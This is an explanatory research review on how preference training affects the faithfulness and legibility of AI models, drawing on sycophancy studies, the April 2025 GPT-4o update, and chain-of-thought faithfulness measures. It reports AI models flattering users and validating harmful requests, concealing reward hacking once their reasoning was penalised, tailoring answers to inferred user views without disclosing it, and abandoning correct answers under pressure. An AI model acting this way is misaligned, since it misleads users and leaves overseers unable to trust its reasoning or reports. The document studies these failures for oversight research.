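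People didn't know who had written the posts, so they had no way to reward the hints that pointed in the right direction. The preference data suggest that this is why the training helped so little. On AI-written posts, when one set of hints pointed towards AI authorship and the other towards a human author, people preferred the correct set only 50.8 per cent of the time. They chose the longer set 58.7 per cent of the time when it had at least 50 more words.

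Like the model in the OpenAI mathematics experiment, the model trained to classify posts was better at getting answers right than at explaining them. It classified 85.6 per cent of posts correctly, but people reading its hints were right only 54.7 per cent of the time. Training rewarded the model only for its own accuracy, which did not encourage it to write hints that people could use.

Training on decisions worked much better, but it may not have made people better at checking. In the first round of data collection, participants largely followed the hints: they identified AI-written posts correctly 65.3 per cent of the time when the hints suggested an AI author, but only 37.3 per cent of the time when they suggested a human one. After training on decisions, the hints suggested the right author for 81.4 per cent of AI-written posts, compared with less than 40 per cent for every other version.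 So participants may have been following the model's unstated verdict instead of evaluating the evidence, in which case the hints would mislead them whenever the model was wrong. Comparing people's decisions on posts that the model misjudged would help to settle this.

The simulator also overestimated how well people would do with the hints trained against it. It predicted that they would be right 71.2 per cent of the time, but they were right 63.7 per cent of the time. It underestimated how well they would do with the preference-trained hints, predicting 51.4 per cent when the actual figure was 54.3. This is what one would expect from over-optimisation against the simulator. People's decisions are a better training target than their preferences, but developers still need to test the result on people.

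In a second task, Shu and colleagues had 480 people guess the party of American politicians from short speeches. Hints from a model trained on decisions raised accuracy to 61.7 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent without hints and 51.2 per cent with hints from an untrained model. They didn't test preference training on this task.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that trained no models, found a similar mismatch between how much people liked advice and how useful it was. The researchers had 98 people judge 40 factual claims as true or false and let them ask for advice. They wrote the advice in eight styles, including a direct statement of the key fact, a step-by-step explanation and a set of probing questions. They also included misleading styles, such as one that mixed the facts with obvious absurdities.

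The style participants liked most added background and reworded the key point in a way that drew attention away from it. It raised accuracy by about 10 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by about 22 points, and the direct statement was also among the most effective, but participants ranked both in the middle for preference. Even the absurd style raised accuracy by about 18 points, perhaps because people who noticed the nonsense examined the claim more carefully.

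These differences are only suggestive. Each style appeared with the same five claims every time, so some styles may have had claims on which advice was more helpful. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory for similar reasons. But the results agree with older research that Shu and colleagues cite. In 2020 Buçinca and others found that which explanations people trusted and preferred didn't predict how well they performed with them. In 2021 Buçinca's group found that people gave the lowest ratings to the design that helped them most.

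People's confidence was no better a guide to accuracy than their preferences. In the 2026 study, confidence rose after all eight styles of advice, including the probing questions, which didn't improve accuracy.

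## What released models and training records show

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to isolate one cause. Developers' records cover much larger models, including one that hundreds of millions of people were using, but developers usually change several things at once in real training. Readers can learn from these records how a model behaved, but they can rarely tell why it behaved that way unless there is a second model that differs only in its preference training.

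### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

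OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, describes an update that combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

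A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If clicks have 20 per cent of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.8 to 0.4. Raising the weight of clicks to 30 per cent leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.7 to 0.6. A second increase of the same size, to 40 per cent, makes the flattering reply win by 0.8 to 0.6. The candid reply would still win if either increase were tested alone.

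OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between responses, and usage, so it was a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to earn more thumbs-ups.

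Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials went well. It also said it was changing how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, an approach similar to the hindsight ratings in the shop experiment.

The episode bears on faithfulness to input more than on the other two properties. If a user uploads a weak business plan and the model calls it brilliant, the model has misdescribed the plan. But most of the behaviour OpenAI describes, such as encouraging someone's anger, doesn't involve misreporting a document. Neither account includes measurements of whether the model's stated reasons became less faithful or its errors became harder for people to spot.

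The previous version of GPT-4o is a rough comparison model, because the update changed memory and data as well as adding the new reward. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The episode is good evidence that a developer can make a model more sycophantic while its measures of user approval look healthy, but weaker evidence about how much of the change came from the thumbs-up reward. People noticed the flattery within days because it was in the text. They could not have noticed from the text that a model had started hiding its use of an answer booklet.

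### How much do raters reward agreement?

If raters prefer agreement, that preference should appear in the comparisons developers train on. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and reported that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Their work made preference data a standard explanation for sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested that explanation more carefully in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, because agreeing is often right, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. A language model labelled each user claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, then scored the response from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its classifications of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority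 on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

They applied this to three public collections. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted for one of two models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, which the researchers split into pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, and the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

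| | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference for agreement weak and note that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Results varied by dataset when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a mistaken view of who is to blame for a quarrel, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When stakes were high, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more (16.3 points, against 7.8 when stakes were low) and HH-RLHF's workers favoured it less (2.9 against 12.5).

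So raters don't generally reward flattery, but some groups reward some kinds of it. The two sets of raters also had different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Voters on a public website can pick whichever response they like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking more about values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that if a dataset contains many valid claims, raters could have good reasons to favor agreement, but a model trained on their choices could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

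A weak preference in the data can have a large effect after strong optimisation. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable response 59 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36 in the Bradley–Terry model. If agreeable responses start at 30 per cent and a reward model learns exactly this difference, the formula for the optimum of RLHF gives them a share of 38 per cent at β = 1, 64 per cent at β = 0.25 and 94 per cent at β = 0.1. This assumes that no other reward opposes agreement, though OpenAI's main reward signal apparently did until the April update.

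Developers often use a language model to judge responses against written criteria, and these criteria, like preference data, may be a source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make such a judge favour sycophantic responses, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised these values and, for comparison, on criteria that played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with the criteria that emphasised them. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment isolates the effect of the criteria, but it is close to a worst case because the researchers selected values they expected to increase sycophancy.

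Researchers gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. This was the largest effect they measured in deployed models, and it involved no further training. A long, impersonal text in the same position slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. OpenAI also reported that memory of past conversations had worsened sycophancy in some cases. So if a product becomes more sycophantic after its developer adds memory, the reward used in training may not have changed.

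### Length and formatting

Raters' choices also depend on how an answer looks. A ranking of models based on votes can correct for this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ(x_A − x_B)),

where x is a feature such as length and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. If model A wins 60 per cent of its votes against model B, its score is about 0.41 higher. If 0.30 of that comes from writing longer answers, the corrected difference is 0.11, and A would be expected to win only about 53 per cent of votes at equal length.

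In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of responses. Length affected users' votes much more than headings, lists or bold type did. GPT-4o mini fell in the corrected ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

If a model's ranking falls after correction for length and formatting, that doesn't prove that voters were fooled. An answer may be longer because it includes the working a reader needs to check it, and headings can make a long answer easier to search. The correction discounts these useful features as well as padding. To distinguish their effects, researchers would have to measure whether readers of the longer answers caught more errors. The rankings also compare different companies' models, which differ in far more than preference optimisation.

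Developers can make a similar correction before training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 66,000 preference pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall, to keep the reward model from simply learning to favour length. An earlier DeepSeek model compared the responses in each pair four times, in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. Matching lengths guards against one known bias but doesn't address flattery or false precision, and the labels still came from a model.

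### A reward for readable reasoning

DeepSeek's records also contain evidence against the view that catering to readers makes text worse. To reduce the language mixing that appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company gave the released model an extra reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

A 200-word passage with 30 words in the wrong language would score 0.85. DeepSeek reports that the reward made the reasoning more readable, in line with what people prefer, but slightly reduced performance, which is another example of a legibility tax.

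The evidence is limited because the reward is based on a word count rather than readers' judgments. Reasoning could be entirely in English and still skip every important step. The result shows that people can prefer more readable reasoning, but it doesn't show that training on their ratings would have had the same effect.

The scores DeepSeek published for successive versions give a rough idea of what else changed. All are percentages except the programming rating.

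| | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | After more supervised training | Released R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
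| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Wins in judged comparisons (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The version in the second column hadn't yet had the reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero good at reasoning, so its mathematics score doesn't show the effect of making outputs more readable. The version in the third column, a fairer comparison, was worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and science but better at programming. Those two versions differed in their starting examples as well as in the language reward.

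Only the last stage used preference rewards. During that stage, the model's score in judged comparisons rose by more than 25 points, even after correcting for length. Its accuracy on questions about a supplied passage also rose, from 88.7 to 92.2 per cent. Of these scores, that accuracy comes closest to measuring faithfulness to input, and it shows no sign of harm. But the same stage also rewarded correct answers, so the preference rewards might have done harm that the other rewards offset. Separating the two effects would require a copy of the model that went through the last stage without the preference rewards.

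DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, so a readable answer can follow unreadable reasoning. Jose reported this pattern in 2025 in a comparison of 14 reasoning models, with Claude models as the exception. It matters little to readers who only want to check the answer, because the answer is clear, but those who want to know how the model reached it have only a summary that may have little to do with the reasoning before it. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the unreadable reasoning isn't in itself evidence against preference optimisation.

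### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

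Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while hacking-related features in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If we treat those features as a count of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

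This record is stronger than most because Google could compare it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the reward. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This run didn't use user preferences, so it isn't evidence about preference optimisation itself. It does support one step in the argument about hidden processes, that penalising admissions can remove them without removing the behaviour. Raters apply a similar penalty when they mark down a response for admitting the use of a forbidden booklet. In most current products, raters see only the answer, so the pressure on the reasoning would be indirect. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how pressure on the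 answer can spread to the reasoning. Some developers also score reasoning deliberately, as DeepSeek did for safety. Testing whether that reward made R1's reasoning less candid would require a version trained without it.

### Disclosing a user's influence

Tests of finished models measure how often they reveal that a user's preferences affected an answer. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of what the user would like to hear. The preferences concerned politics, ethics, elitism, trust in authority and the user's own expertise. Sometimes the model read a summary that stated the preference, and sometimes it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails, notes or browsing history.

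All 15 models stated a decision to tailor the answer less often when they had to infer the user's preference. Difficulty inferring it doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each of the 11 models that took a separate test identified the user's side more than 80 per cent of the time. Undisclosed tailoring was more common with inferred preferences in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Instructions helped only a little. In seven models, asking them to say where relevant information came from narrowed the gap between preferences in the user's message and preferences in a tool's output. With Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed tailoring to the user's message increased. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. Two other models acted as monitors, and access to the reasoning detectably helped the newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna,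 only when the preference was in the user's message.

These rates may overstate concealment. Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers matched the user's preference, depending on the condition. Each question had two sides, so a model that took the same side whatever the user thought would match half the time, with no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only questions on which the model was uncommitted without the cue, but a long email chain could still prompt a model to take a side without determining which side it took.

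The results matter most for assistants with memory, which often have to infer what a user thinks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile makes inappropriate agreement more common, and Gema and colleagues found that models disclose inferred preferences less often than stated ones. Users of these assistants may therefore get answers that are more tailored but show fewer signs of it. However, nobody has measured both effects in the same models.

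Neither result shows what preference optimisation contributed, and researchers sometimes assume its effect without testing it. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, then told them they were wrong, whatever they had answered. Average accuracy fell from 60.4 to 54.2 per cent. Jittham says an explanation based on RLHF fits the data well, but the study included no model without RLHF. The task was also hard enough that giving some weight to a confident user might be sensible. The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper also reports that models abandoned a right answer in 19.4 per cent of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1 per cent, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, not 6.

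Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team compared stages of Gemini's training and concluded that most of the model's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised training, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The finding is informal and concerns one family of models, but it means that a fault in a finished chat model could easily have arisen before any preference training.

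Of the models that Gema and colleagues tested, OLMo 3.1-32B had the largest gap between preferences in the user's message and preferences in a tool's output. It belongs to the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released a version from each training stage, so researchers could find out at which stage the gap appeared by running the same questions on each version.

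## What would show that the cost grows with capability

To test the strong claim, researchers need to measure the cost of preference training at several levels of capability.

### The cost as a before-and-after difference

For a model at capability level c,

cost(c) = F_before(c) − F_after(c),

where F is a score for faithfulness or legibility and both scores come from the same starting model. The strong claim says that cost(c) rises with c.

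Researchers have also compared models of different sizes to measure the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses through alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models with and without a prompt that presented them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. On one set of tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. On another, it lowered scores slightly, by an amount that hardly depended on size. A trend in one kind of score therefore doesn't predict the trend in others, so each property needs its own test.

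A drop in score from one product generation to the next doesn't establish the strong claim, because both scores were measured after preference training. Suppose one product scores 0.74 and its more capable successor scores 0.70. If the successor scored 0.71 before preference training, that training lowered its score by only 0.01, and the rest of the difference came from something else, such as new pretraining data.

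Now suppose that someone has tested both models at both stages:

| | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Large model | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The large model's cost is higher by 0.09. If each of the four scores comes from 1,000 independent items, the standard error of that difference is

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30)/1,000] ≈ 0.026,

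which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.14.

This holds only if the items are independent. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, had 28,704 paired observations but only 87 distinct questions, so they calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. If the 1,000 items in the example were ten rewordings each of 100 questions, and a model always treated rewordings of the same question alike, the interval would widen to about −0.07 to 0.25.

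### Why two sizes and one run each are not enough

Even with independent items, the interval applies only to these models. Repeating the preference training with a different random seed would produce slightly different models with different scores. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, including that variation widens the interval to about −0.01 to 0.19, which includes zero. Five runs at each size would narrow it to about 0.03 to 0.15.

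De Marez and colleagues found a similar contrast when they studied whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. Instruction tuning had a clear average benefit when they treated questions as the sample, but not when they treated their 23 pairs of models as the sample, because the direction of the effect varied with model size.

Some variation between runs has little to do with faithfulness. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) averaged the results of DPO training for faithfulness over three seeds and found them generally stable. Llama-3.1 8B varied more on two tasks, mainly because it sometimes failed to follow the required output format. A study should therefore report format failures separately.

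Comparing two model sizes also can't show the shape of a trend. The cost might rise from 0.06 to 0.15 and then fall to 0.05 in an even larger model. Gao and colleagues warn that they may have missed trends because their work on over-optimisation compared only two sizes of chat model. Three sizes may not be enough either. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, the middle of three Llama 2 models seemed the most faithful on both easier and harder addition problems, but the sizes were too far apart to show whether faithfulness really peaked at the same size for both.

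### A study that could show a trend

A convincing study could start with five models from one family, ranging from perhaps 1 to 100 billion parameters, with the same pretraining data and instruction tuning. Size is an imperfect measure of capability, so the researchers should also test each starting model's ability separately and include the results in the analysis. They would then train each model at three strengths of preference pressure, with a control for each strength, and repeat every run with five seeds, for a total of 150 training runs (5 models × 3 strengths × 2 conditions × 5 seeds).

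In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, so a large developer can feasibly test a wide range of sizes. They were studying general performance, and warned that conclusions from small models alone could be wrong for larger ones.

The control models should get the same amount of further training on the same prompts and responses, but without the preferences. If both arms start from the same model, its score cancels out:

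excess cost = F_control − F_preference.

Without a control, a loss might come from any further training, for example because the model forgets some of what it learned earlier.

The most obvious control is supervised training on the preferred responses. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used it on Olmo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model gave up a correct answer under pressure about 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent after. Supervised training produced less than half of that increase. But the preferred responses still reflect the preferences used to select them, so a cleaner control would use DPO on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels.

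Blank and colleagues also reversed the labels on the part of the data that pairs a strong model's responses with a weak model's. Training on the original labels, which favoured the strong model, gave a rate of 35 per cent, and training on the reversed labels gave 0.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the direction of the preferences mattered, not just the extra training. A study of faithfulness could include the same check at a few model sizes.

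Their results also show why it matters which model writes the responses. On average, the preferred responses agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did, yet the trained model became more sycophantic when the preferred responses came from a more sycophantic model than the rejected ones did. In Bai and colleagues' study, nearly all the comparisons were of responses from 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write differently, which may have contributed to their poorer results. It would be better to have each model write its own pairs and the same group of raters compare them. The training texts would then differ between model sizes, so the researchers should repeat part of the study with a shared set of responses.

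### Matching the difficulty of the tasks

If every model answers the same questions, the questions will be easier for the large model. One remedy is to use only questions that all the models get right. Blank and colleagues chose 1,000 such questions, and De Marez and colleagues compared each pair of models on the items both got right without pressure. But a large model may be nearly certain of an answer that a small model only just gets right.

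*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's lead, or how strongly it favours its own answer over an alternative, on a log-odds scale. A hint makes the model switch to the suggested answer only if it shifts the log-odds towards that answer by at least the size of the lead. Suppose that before training the lead is 1 and a hint shifts the log-odds by 2, so the model switches. After training, the lead is 4 and the hint shifts the log-odds by 3, so the model keeps its answer even though the hint now has a larger effect.

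Across the models Yao and colleagues tested, the stages after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. Matching tasks on accuracy therefore doesn't match how firmly models hold their answers. A cue test of faithfulness counts only the questions where the model switches its answer, so the scores before and after training may come from quite different questions. To address this, Yao and colleagues sorted questions by the size of the lead and compared models where their leads were equal.

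Researchers could repeat this across model sizes, using one set of questions common to all the models to keep the subject matter constant, and another chosen so that the models have similar accuracy and lead, to keep the difficulty constant. If the cost grows on the common questions but not on the matched ones, the trend may come from differences in difficulty.

### Matching the preference pressure

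The same training settings can change some models more than others. Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter model had drifted less from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than their 1.2-billion-parameter model after the same number of training steps. Researchers comparing models therefore have to match them on either KL divergence or reward gained.

Comparing models at equal KL can give a different result from comparing them at equal reward gain. Suppose a small model's reward rises by √KL and a large model's by 0.8 × √KL, and each model loses 0.01 of faithfulness per unit of KL. At a KL of 9, both lose 0.09, so the loss doesn't grow with capability. But to gain 3 points of reward, the small model needs a KL of 9 and the large one needs about 14, so the large model loses more faithfulness, about 0.14.

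Matching on KL shows whether an equal change does more harm to a larger model. Matching on reward shows how much harm comes with the same improvement in ratings, which is closer to a developer's practical choice. Bai and colleagues found roughly parallel curves of reward against √KL across sizes when they trained and scored all the models with the same reward models. If that held in the new study, the two methods would give similar answers.

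To match models on KL, researchers can train each one with several penalty strengths and select runs that end at similar values, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) did when comparing reward methods. Best-of-n selection offers a cheaper first test, since Gao and colleagues calculate its KL from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Selecting the best of 16 responses gives a KL of about 1.84 at any model size. But this figure isn't comparable to the KL of a model trained by reinforcement learning, because the two methods achieve very different gains for the same KL.

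Matching models on reward requires scoring them all with the same scorer, one that wasn't used in training. Scores from different reward models can't show that models were trained under equal pressure. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), the reward model that gave the lowest average score during training produced the best final model, and the one that gave the highest produced the worst.

Equal pressure can still affect different features in models of different sizes. Small models rely more on length, for example, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same reliance under tighter KL limits. Under the same pressure, a small model might write longer answers while a large one hides a forbidden cue. Testing several levels of pressure would help show whether the small model also hides the cue when the pressure is higher. Models of all sizes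 should also use the same number of comparisons, since Aouad and colleagues point out that the KL at which true quality starts to fall depends on that number.

### A fixed judge or an improving one

Legibility results also depend on who checks the answers. A fixed judge, such as a group of people given the same time and tools for every model, shows whether people fall behind as models improve. To test whether assisted checking keeps up, the judge has to improve too, for example by using the best checking assistant available when each model appears.

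Suppose preference training raises the rate at which unaided people accept wrong answers by 5 points for a small model and 15 points for a large one. Suppose also that when people have assistants that improve alongside the models, the rate rises by 5 points for both. The strong claim, that the cost grows with capability, would then be true only for unaided people.

Researchers would have to decide in advance how the judge improves. One option is to give the verifier a fixed fraction of the model's computing power, but a constant gap may not keep the task equally hard. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) rated overseers and the systems they oversee on a scale like that used for chess players. With a gap of 400 points, it estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debates, but about 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three other games. These rates fell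 further for stronger systems.

Judges can also be too weak to detect any change. If they accept every wrong answer both before and after preference training, the study will measure no effect, even though the judges can't check the answers. A pilot study should confirm that the judges catch some errors and miss others at every model size.

Small changes in the judge may matter less. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gave two small models parts of 12 models' reasoning and measured how often they could reach the right answer from it. The two small models ranked the 12 similarly, with an average correlation of 0.90, and a somewhat stronger model gave similar rankings. But judges that produce the same ranking can still give different estimates of how much larger one cost is than another, and the strong claim is about those differences in size.

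### Which results would count

The researchers could summarise the trend with the line

excess cost = a + b × log₁₀(size),

where b is the increase in cost for each tenfold increase in size, and then repeat the analysis with measured ability in place of size. They should decide beforehand how large b must be to matter, perhaps 0.02.

| Result | What it would mean for the strong claim |
|---|---|
| b is clearly above 0.02, whether the models are matched on KL or on reward | For |
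| b is clearly below 0.02, at pressures strong enough to raise ratings | Against a trend large enough to matter |
| The interval for b runs from −0.03 to 0.08 | Neither; the study is too small |
| The loss grows with size, but equally in the control models | Against preferences as the cause of the growth |
| The cost grows with only one way of matching pressure | For a narrower claim about that comparison |
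| The cost grows with a fixed judge but not with an improving one | For unaided people only |
| A newer product is less faithful than an older one | Neither |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers makes larger models harder to follow | Neither; nobody's preferences were involved |

Whether the cost appears to grow with capability can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If the share of faithful answers falls from 60 to 50 per cent in a small model and from 95 to 88 per cent in a large one, the large model loses fewer percentage points. But its share of unfaithful answers more than doubles, from 5 to 12 per cent, while the small model's rises by only a quarter, from 40 to 50 per cent. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results and report both.

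A clear result in one model family would still need to be repeated in another. Yao and colleagues found that with each stage of post-training, including DPO, OLMo 2 became more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, did this most often after supervised training, and DPO lowered the rate. A trend that appeared in only one of these families might come from its developers' choice of data rather than from preference optimisation in general.

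## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Since 2023, researchers have compared large models with small ones and new models with old ones. Some found that larger models explain themselves less faithfully and others found the opposite, partly because they measured different things. None of the studies isolated the effect of preference training at several model sizes, so they can't settle the strong claim. They do show other changes as models grow, some of which could increase or reduce any harm from preference training.

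### Does the reasoning change the answer?

The oldest of these results comes from Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which began by testing a single chat model of 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each one off after every sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer is the same however little of the reasoning the model has seen, the answer was probably fixed before the model started writing.

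The model's reasoning changed its answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without written reasoning, the model got 28 per cent of the algebra problems right and 96 per cent of the easiest science questions. Across the eight tasks, the better it did without reasoning, the less often reasoning changed its answer, with only one clear exception.

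The team also tested whether the reasoning text helped the model in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the model wasn't using the extra length for calculations it didn't write out. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so the model wasn't encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

To compare sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure on a series of models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters:

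same-answer rate = answers that are the same with and without reasoning ÷ all answers.

The researchers treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than the 13-billion-parameter one. On six, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate of any size. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, perhaps because they couldn't use it. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, the rate rose with model size and was higher for easier sums.

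One of those problems was 264 + 964. A large model may get 1,228 without writing out any steps, and it will give the same answer after adding the hundreds and the tens in writing. The measure then scores the reasoning as less faithful, even if the written steps fairly describe what the model did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion can still be faithful. A high rate of matching answers means the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach them, which removes one reason to trust that reasoning but doesn't make it false.

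This comparison varied model size and kept the questions and prompts the same. All the models had gone through RLHF, so the trend could come from size alone or from an interaction between size and RLHF. The researchers didn't test models without RLHF, but they suggest that such models might rely more on their own reasoning, since pretraining teaches a model to continue the text it is given.

### Correcting for favourite letters

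A weak model often has a favourite letter in multiple-choice tests. If it answers "A" to everything, its answers will be the same with and without reasoning, and Lanham's measure will call it highly unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* corrects for this by asking each question again without reasoning, with the options in a different order, and counting how often the model picks the same letter as before:

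corrected rate = same-answer rate ÷ share of answers with the same letter after shuffling.

Suppose a small model gives the same answer with and without reasoning 70 per cent of the time, and picks the same letter 70 per cent of the time after the answer options are shuffled. Its corrected rate is 1, so a habit of picking certain letters could account for all of its apparent unfaithfulness. A larger model with figures of 90 and 30 per cent has a corrected rate of 3.

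The study applied both measures to three model families. In the Pythia models, which had been trained with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, the same-answer rate fell and then rose as size increased, as in Lanham's results. But the low point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and the correction flattened most of the curve. Among the Llama 2 chat models, which had been trained with RLHF, the larger ones looked less faithful on both measures. The FLAN-T5 models alone showed no trend, though the rate rose when the researchers added FLAN-UL2, a larger related model.

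The FLAN models had only instruction tuning. If their rise is real, larger models can come to depend less on their reasoning without any preference optimisation. The evidence is thin because it rests on one model that differs from the others in more than size.

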